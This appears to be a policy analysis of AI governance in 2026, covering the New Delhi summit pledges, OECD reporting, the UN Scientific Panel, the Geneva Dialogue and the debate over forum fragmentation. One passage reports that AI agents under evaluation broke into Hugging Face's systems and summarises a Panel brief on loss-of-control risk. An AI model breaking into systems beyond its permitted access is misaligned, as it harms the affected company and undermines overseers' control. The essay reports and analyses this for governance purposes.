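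Four signatories, and very probably five, have therefore reported since making the pledges. Companies that used version 2.0 of the form had to answer question 20, on usage data, but they could answer "no". The box on languages is optional. Filing a report is therefore weak evidence of progress on usage data and no evidence of progress on languages.

According to the OECD (2026), over 50 organisations had pledged by the launch in May to report with version 2.0. Fewer than half had done so by the end of November. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not.

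The absence of the four Indian signatories is the most surprising. Sarvam AI launched a model at the summit that supports 22 Indian languages, so it should have had more to say about multilingual testing than most companies. The eligibility rules do not explain the absence, because Infosys, also an Indian company, reported in both years. Smaller companies may lack the staff to report, a problem Bogen and colleagues found among small and medium-sized developers, or they may see little benefit in a form their customers do not read.

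### The Trusted AI Commons

The summit was also connected to the OECD through GPAI. India's IT ministry hosted a meeting of the GPAI Council in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the summit. The co-chairs were Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, and Bae Kyunghoon, South Korea's science minister.

The summary, GPAI (2026), listed the projects that ministers named as priorities. One was to make the Hiroshima framework easier to use and bring in more participants. Another was to expand the OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, an online collection of methods for testing and managing AI systems, and to contribute to the Trusted AI Commons. The OECD had opened a call for open-source tools for the catalogue three days earlier, at a session in New Delhi with the summit's organisers, the UK AI Security Institute, the Mozilla Foundation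 and others.

The summit's Commons is meant to cover good practices as well as tools and benchmarks, according to The Asia Group. EnterpriseAM calls it voluntary and non-binding. It was reportedly renamed from "AI Safety Commons", but this hardly affects the plan, since a test for harmful output is equally useful in a collection called "trusted".

The OECD's catalogue already exists, and throughout version 2.0 of the questionnaire companies can name the tools they use from it or propose new ones. A company that built a test for Tamil could therefore mention it in its report and submit it to the catalogue, and the OECD could pass it on to the Commons. Every step is optional, and the co-chairs did not say how the catalogue would contribute to the Commons or who would choose the tools. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of the summit's results, includes a plan for the collection, called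 the "Framework for the Trusted AI Commons", but no working collection.

### Reusing a form that the G7 designed

Continuity is the best reason for using the Hiroshima framework. The summit series has no secretariat, and India could not oblige Switzerland to follow up on promises made in New Delhi. The OECD has permanent staff, invites companies to update their reports every year and will presumably keep asking about the two pledges whoever hosts the next summit. Most of the large signatories already knew the OECD's reporting form. A separate Indian questionnaire would have taken them more time and might well have disappeared within a year.

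The main objection is that the arrangement is not enforced. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* points out that a company can give incorrect facts in the questionnaire because nobody evaluates the answers. It proposes that governments require companies to report, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. This would address companies that stay away, such as Meta, but someone would still have to check the reports for vague or false answers. Bogen and colleagues suggested a more modest step, in which companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined. A stricter system might also drive companies away, since the present one attracts them partly because it requires so little.

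The framework's origin is also a problem, because the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies that did not include India, wrote the code with the EU. India presented the summit as a platform for the Global South, but under the rules in force that January, companies from Kenya or Indonesia could not have used the suggested reporting channel. Neither could companies from the United Arab Emirates, which is due to host the summit in 2028.

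This mattered little for the Commitments, because all eleven signatories come from countries whose companies may report. Indian concerns also made it into the form despite the G7's authorship, as the two new items show. The limit on whose companies may report would matter more if later hosts wanted companies from the excluded countries to sign. The OECD could solve that by opening the form to every country in the Friends Group, as Bogen and colleagues recommended, without reopening the code.

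## The UN bodies begin work and the dispute over fragmentation

### The Panel's first two publications

The Panel held its first meeting online on 3 March 2026, less than two weeks after the New Delhi summit. Its members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Bengio had just presented the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and Ressa is a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The General Assembly wanted a report in time for the Dialogue in July, which left the Panel about three months. In that time, its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

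The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. According to the UN's page on the report, its central warning is that current safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they regulate but may get it too late to act. Much of the rest concerns concentration. By the Panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters and China has 15%.

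The report contains small errors that reflect how quickly it was written. Its executive summary dates a comparison of old and new jobs from 1945, while the body uses 1940. It also expands GPAI as "general purpose AI partnership" instead of "Global Partnership on AI". The report is labelled preliminary, but the Panel will need to check its work more carefully because it asks governments to rely on its evidence.

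The second publication came on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release, summarises the Panel's brief on the incident. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The Panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. It suggested adapting the incident reporting and independent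 scrutiny used in aviation and medicine.

A UN body published the brief within months of the incident, unedited and without waiting for its next annual report. This matters for the argument about forums because critics of the UN usually call it slow.

### Who sits on the Panel, and for whom

Critics had questioned the Panel's independence since the vote in February, when the United States objected to the selection process and Ukraine to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. The UN's reply rests largely on the members' legal status as "experts on mission", who have each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on matters of substance.

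A member who works for an AI company or owns shares in one could keep the promise to refuse instructions and still have a stake in the Panel's conclusions. Members must declare such interests to the UN, but the report lists only their names and countries, not their employers or declarations.

The Panel wrote that an AI assistant in "a national digital health application" had reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution", but it named neither product. The link in its reference list leads to a magazine article about an assistant from the health business of Sber, a Russian state-controlled bank. Ukraine had objected to Neznamov partly because of his links to a leading state-owned bank. The report does not identify who drafted which passage, so this does not prove that he influenced this one, and the figures may be correct. But naming the product and its maker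 would have let readers judge the claim.

The Panel's funding raises fewer questions so far. The secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organization, and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. The list includes no AI developers, but it is short for a body that the General Assembly told to manage within existing resources.

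### The Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE, reports delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. By either count, far more countries took part than had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

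At the opening, António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). He said any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust", with the safety of children as a priority.

The governments' statements showed little agreement beyond access to the technology. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compared them. The statements of Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, which includes India, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law, although Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February. The post concluded that universal access to AI was the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue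 could deliver commitments.

*国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026), an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Song Haitao, a Panel member who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, presented the Panel's findings on governance. He said that countries of the Global South lacked the capacity to assess models and audit their security, and that China was building such capacity through the UN. The Panel's report includes the first point but not the praise for China. Song sits on the Panel in a personal capacity, but such praise makes that harder to believe, unless Xinhua mixed what he said for the Panel with what he said for himself.

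The co-chairs' summary came out later. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies lists its four areas of "emerging convergence" in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They are, in short:

- AI is promising for development, but countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
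- Nobody can govern AI alone, so existing initiatives need more "coherence and complementarity", for which the UN is a "distinctive convening platform".

Few governments would object to any of this. The human rights point is the most surprising, because so many delegations had left the subject out of their statements. The co-chairs were freer to include it because nobody had to sign the text.

### What reached Geneva from New Delhi

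Guterres had told the delegates in New Delhi that their discussions would culminate in the Dialogue. The July documents give little support for that. The four areas of convergence do not mention any summit, anything a summit produced, or any other organisation, including the OECD.

The Panel's report mentions New Delhi once, alongside Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, in a list of places where AI developers, governments and scientists already talk to one another. The list also includes the OECD's partnership, standards bodies, an industry forum and conferences in China and Russia. The Panel judged each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a continuous and universal discussion that would complement the others. This recommendation of a UN platform by a UN body is hard to reconcile with the Panel's mandate to avoid prescribing policy.

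The report doesn't mention the summit's charters, playbooks or networks, the Commitments, or the Hiroshima framework. The omission is odd because the Panel wrote about the same problems. It noted that AI developers can supply anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, and that no common standard exists for analysing such data while protecting privacy. Eleven companies had promised such statistics in New Delhi. The Panel also devoted several pages to languages, including an example in which machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The companies' other pledge was to test their systems in more languages, and the Panel could have asked whether such tests would catch an error like that.

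The Panel used the OECD's work on competition, disinformation and teaching, and cited its database of AI incidents. However, the arrangement between the summit and the OECD did not reach the UN.

The Panel did mention one proposal that Guterres had promoted in New Delhi, writing that his Global Fund on AI "may help" to finance capacity in poorer countries. But the fund was already a UN idea before the summit. The two processes were connected more clearly through people. The co-chairs had held a consultation in New Delhi, and civil society groups kept working on the Dialogue from there. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a session in Geneva, held with a research centre at National Law University Delhi, that built on submissions the groups had made to the Dialogue during and after the summit.

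### Do many forums shut out poorer countries?

The most developed complaint about fragmentation comes from a May 2026 South Centre brief by Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish (who uses a single name). They argue that overlapping forums promote competing and sometimes contradictory rules and push developing countries' priorities aside. They want the Dialogue to connect the forums, prevent overlap and direct resources where they are needed. They also want funding for developing countries to take part in future meetings.

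The Panel cited a figure from the UN's trade and development body that supports them: 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, have no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The Dialogue changed this, at least in attendance. If 163 of the UN's 193 members sent delegations, at least 88 of those 118 countries must have been in Geneva, even if all 30 absent states were among the 118. Egriselda López, the co-chair from El Salvador, said at the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that many states had been "eager to finally have a say".

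Narayanan and Danish praise the New Delhi summit for putting the concerns of developing countries at the centre, but that summit was one of the many forums outside the UN, which complicates their case. As host, India could set such an agenda, whereas in a single UN process it would have been one of 193 member states. Narayanan and Danish also concede that many delegates struggle to reach Geneva and New York, partly because of visas, and propose holding the third Dialogue in the Global South. They seem to object mainly to forums that poorer countries cannot enter or influence, and having fewer forums would not by itself solve that problem.

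### Did New Delhi add to the clutter?

Marília Maciel, a digital policy researcher, was less impressed. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises her argument that the summit added charters, coalitions and platforms to a crowded field, with little follow-through from earlier summits, and largely sidelined the UN's work. Narayanan and Danish consider the summit "clearly linked" to the UN processes. The disagreement is partly over which evidence to consider, since they point to the UN bodies' presence in New Delhi, while the wording of the Declaration supports Maciel.

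The number of new products supports her argument. The summit produced or proposed at least nine, including two playbooks, two sets of guiding principles, two "commons", a charter, a network of scientific institutions and an alliance for inclusion. Any one of them could reasonably be defended on the grounds that a voluntary playbook places no burden on those who ignore it, and that a new collection duplicates an old one only if it does the same job. The Trusted AI Commons, for instance, could draw on the OECD's catalogue of tools. This defence is weaker for all nine together, because officials in small ministries have to work out which are worth their time, and five months after the summit neither the Panel's report nor the co-chairs' areas of convergence had singled out any of them.

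### Mapping the forums

As a practical remedy, the EU delegate Daphné Barbotte asked the Dialogue to assess honestly which existing mechanisms had worked, which had duplicated effort and where real gaps remained (*EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 14 May 2026). She named the UN agencies, GPAI, the Council of Europe, the Hiroshima Process and the AI summit series. She also said that trust in AI "cannot rest on self-assessment or voluntary disclosure alone". The Hiroshima framework would currently fail that standard because nobody checks the answers submitted to it.

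This is the most useful proposal in the dispute, since it would replace general complaints about overlap with a list of cases. It would be hard for a diplomatic meeting to carry out, because every forum on the EU's list has governments that founded or fund it, and few of them would welcome a finding that it was redundant. The four areas of convergence call for coherence but do not assess individual forums. The Panel may be better placed to do that. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, found limited evidence that they work in practice, and plans to write a brief on their effectiveness.

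### The case for several forums

The United States objects to the idea of central governance. In February, Michael Kratsios criticized the Dialogue as one of too many international forums, so Washington shares the complaint about their number but rejects the UN as the solution. The objection is overstated given the Dialogue's limited role. EJIL: Talk! describes it as a space that connects the work of the G7, the G20 and the OECD without replacing it, and its summary is not binding. Still, Guterres's call in Geneva for a global mechanism and a future agreement suggests that some of its supporters want it to become more than that, and a government that opposes such an expansion has reason to object early.

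Others defend small forums because they act faster, and the dates support this. G7 leaders agreed on a code of conduct a little over five months after starting the Hiroshima Process. The UN took 22 months to go from adopting the Global Digital Compact to holding the first Dialogue, and nothing was negotiated there. Small forums can also specialise, as when the New Delhi summit obtained the companies' pledges and the OECD added them to its form.

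This defence leaves out legitimacy. Seven governments can agree quickly on a code because the other 186 take no part in the negotiations, but those 186 may then see no reason to follow it. Speed also helps less when the problem is conflicting national rules. The Panel warned that some countries' AI laws already contradict one another. A company that faces two contradictory laws gains nothing from a quick agreement in a group that includes only one of the two countries.

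### One test: two scientific assessments

The International AI Safety Report and the Panel are the best test of whether overlap wastes effort. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the Panel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) traces its mandate to the governments that met at Bletchley.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate from | Countries at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
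| Subject | Capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Experts | More than 100 contributors | 40 members |
| Governments' part | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser | The General Assembly appoints the members |
| Published in 2026 | February | July (preliminary report) and September (brief) |

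The two reports overlap most on the capabilities of advanced systems, security and testing methods. In these areas, the Panel relied openly on the older Safety Report. It cited editions of that report at least eight times, including for the evidence dilemma, which is one of its main ideas. The Panel's chapters on farming, schools, children's rights and neglected languages go well beyond the Safety Report's stated subject. The Panel had only three months to write, and it probably saved time by building on an up-to-date synthesis on the riskiest systems.

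The September brief is harder to defend as a division of labour, because loss of control is the kind of risk the Safety Report exists to cover. But the Panel can present its findings to all 193 member states, most of which had no adviser on the Safety Report.

A less obvious problem is that neither publication is an independent check on the other. A minister who reads the same warning in both might take it as confirmation from two separate sources, although they share a leader and one cites the other. If governments keep both, they would get more from them if the Safety Report covered advanced systems in depth and Panel members who did not help write it reviewed it critically. On this evidence, the duplication is limited and did more good than harm in the first year.

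### Shanghai and division by bloc

Ten days after the Dialogue ended, China held its own meeting, the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, which issued a statement in Shanghai on 17 July (Xinhua, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference*, 2026). Brookings titled its briefing on that season's meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

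Maciel describes fragmentation into too many playbooks, which can be merged or ignored. A split between the United States and China, which together have nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest clusters, would be a different kind of fragmentation. If each gathers partners around its own institutions, no UN mapping exercise will bring the two countries back together. China's proposed organisation for AI cooperation and the American-led Pax Silica are signs of this.

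A conference in Shanghai is only modest evidence of a split, however. China also voted for the Panel, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and took part in the Group of 77 and China's statement in Geneva. So far it has added a forum without leaving the shared ones. Separate technical standards would be much stronger evidence, as would partners having to choose between the two sides' meetings.

### The calendar for 2027

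Governments will have three chances to connect the processes in 2027. Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in the first half of the year, which is also the deadline for the companies' usage statistics. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May, where governments will have the Panel's next annual report to consider and will still need to agree on the "common understandings". The General Assembly then reviews the Global Digital Compact, and possibly the future of both UN bodies, during its 82nd session, which opens in September.
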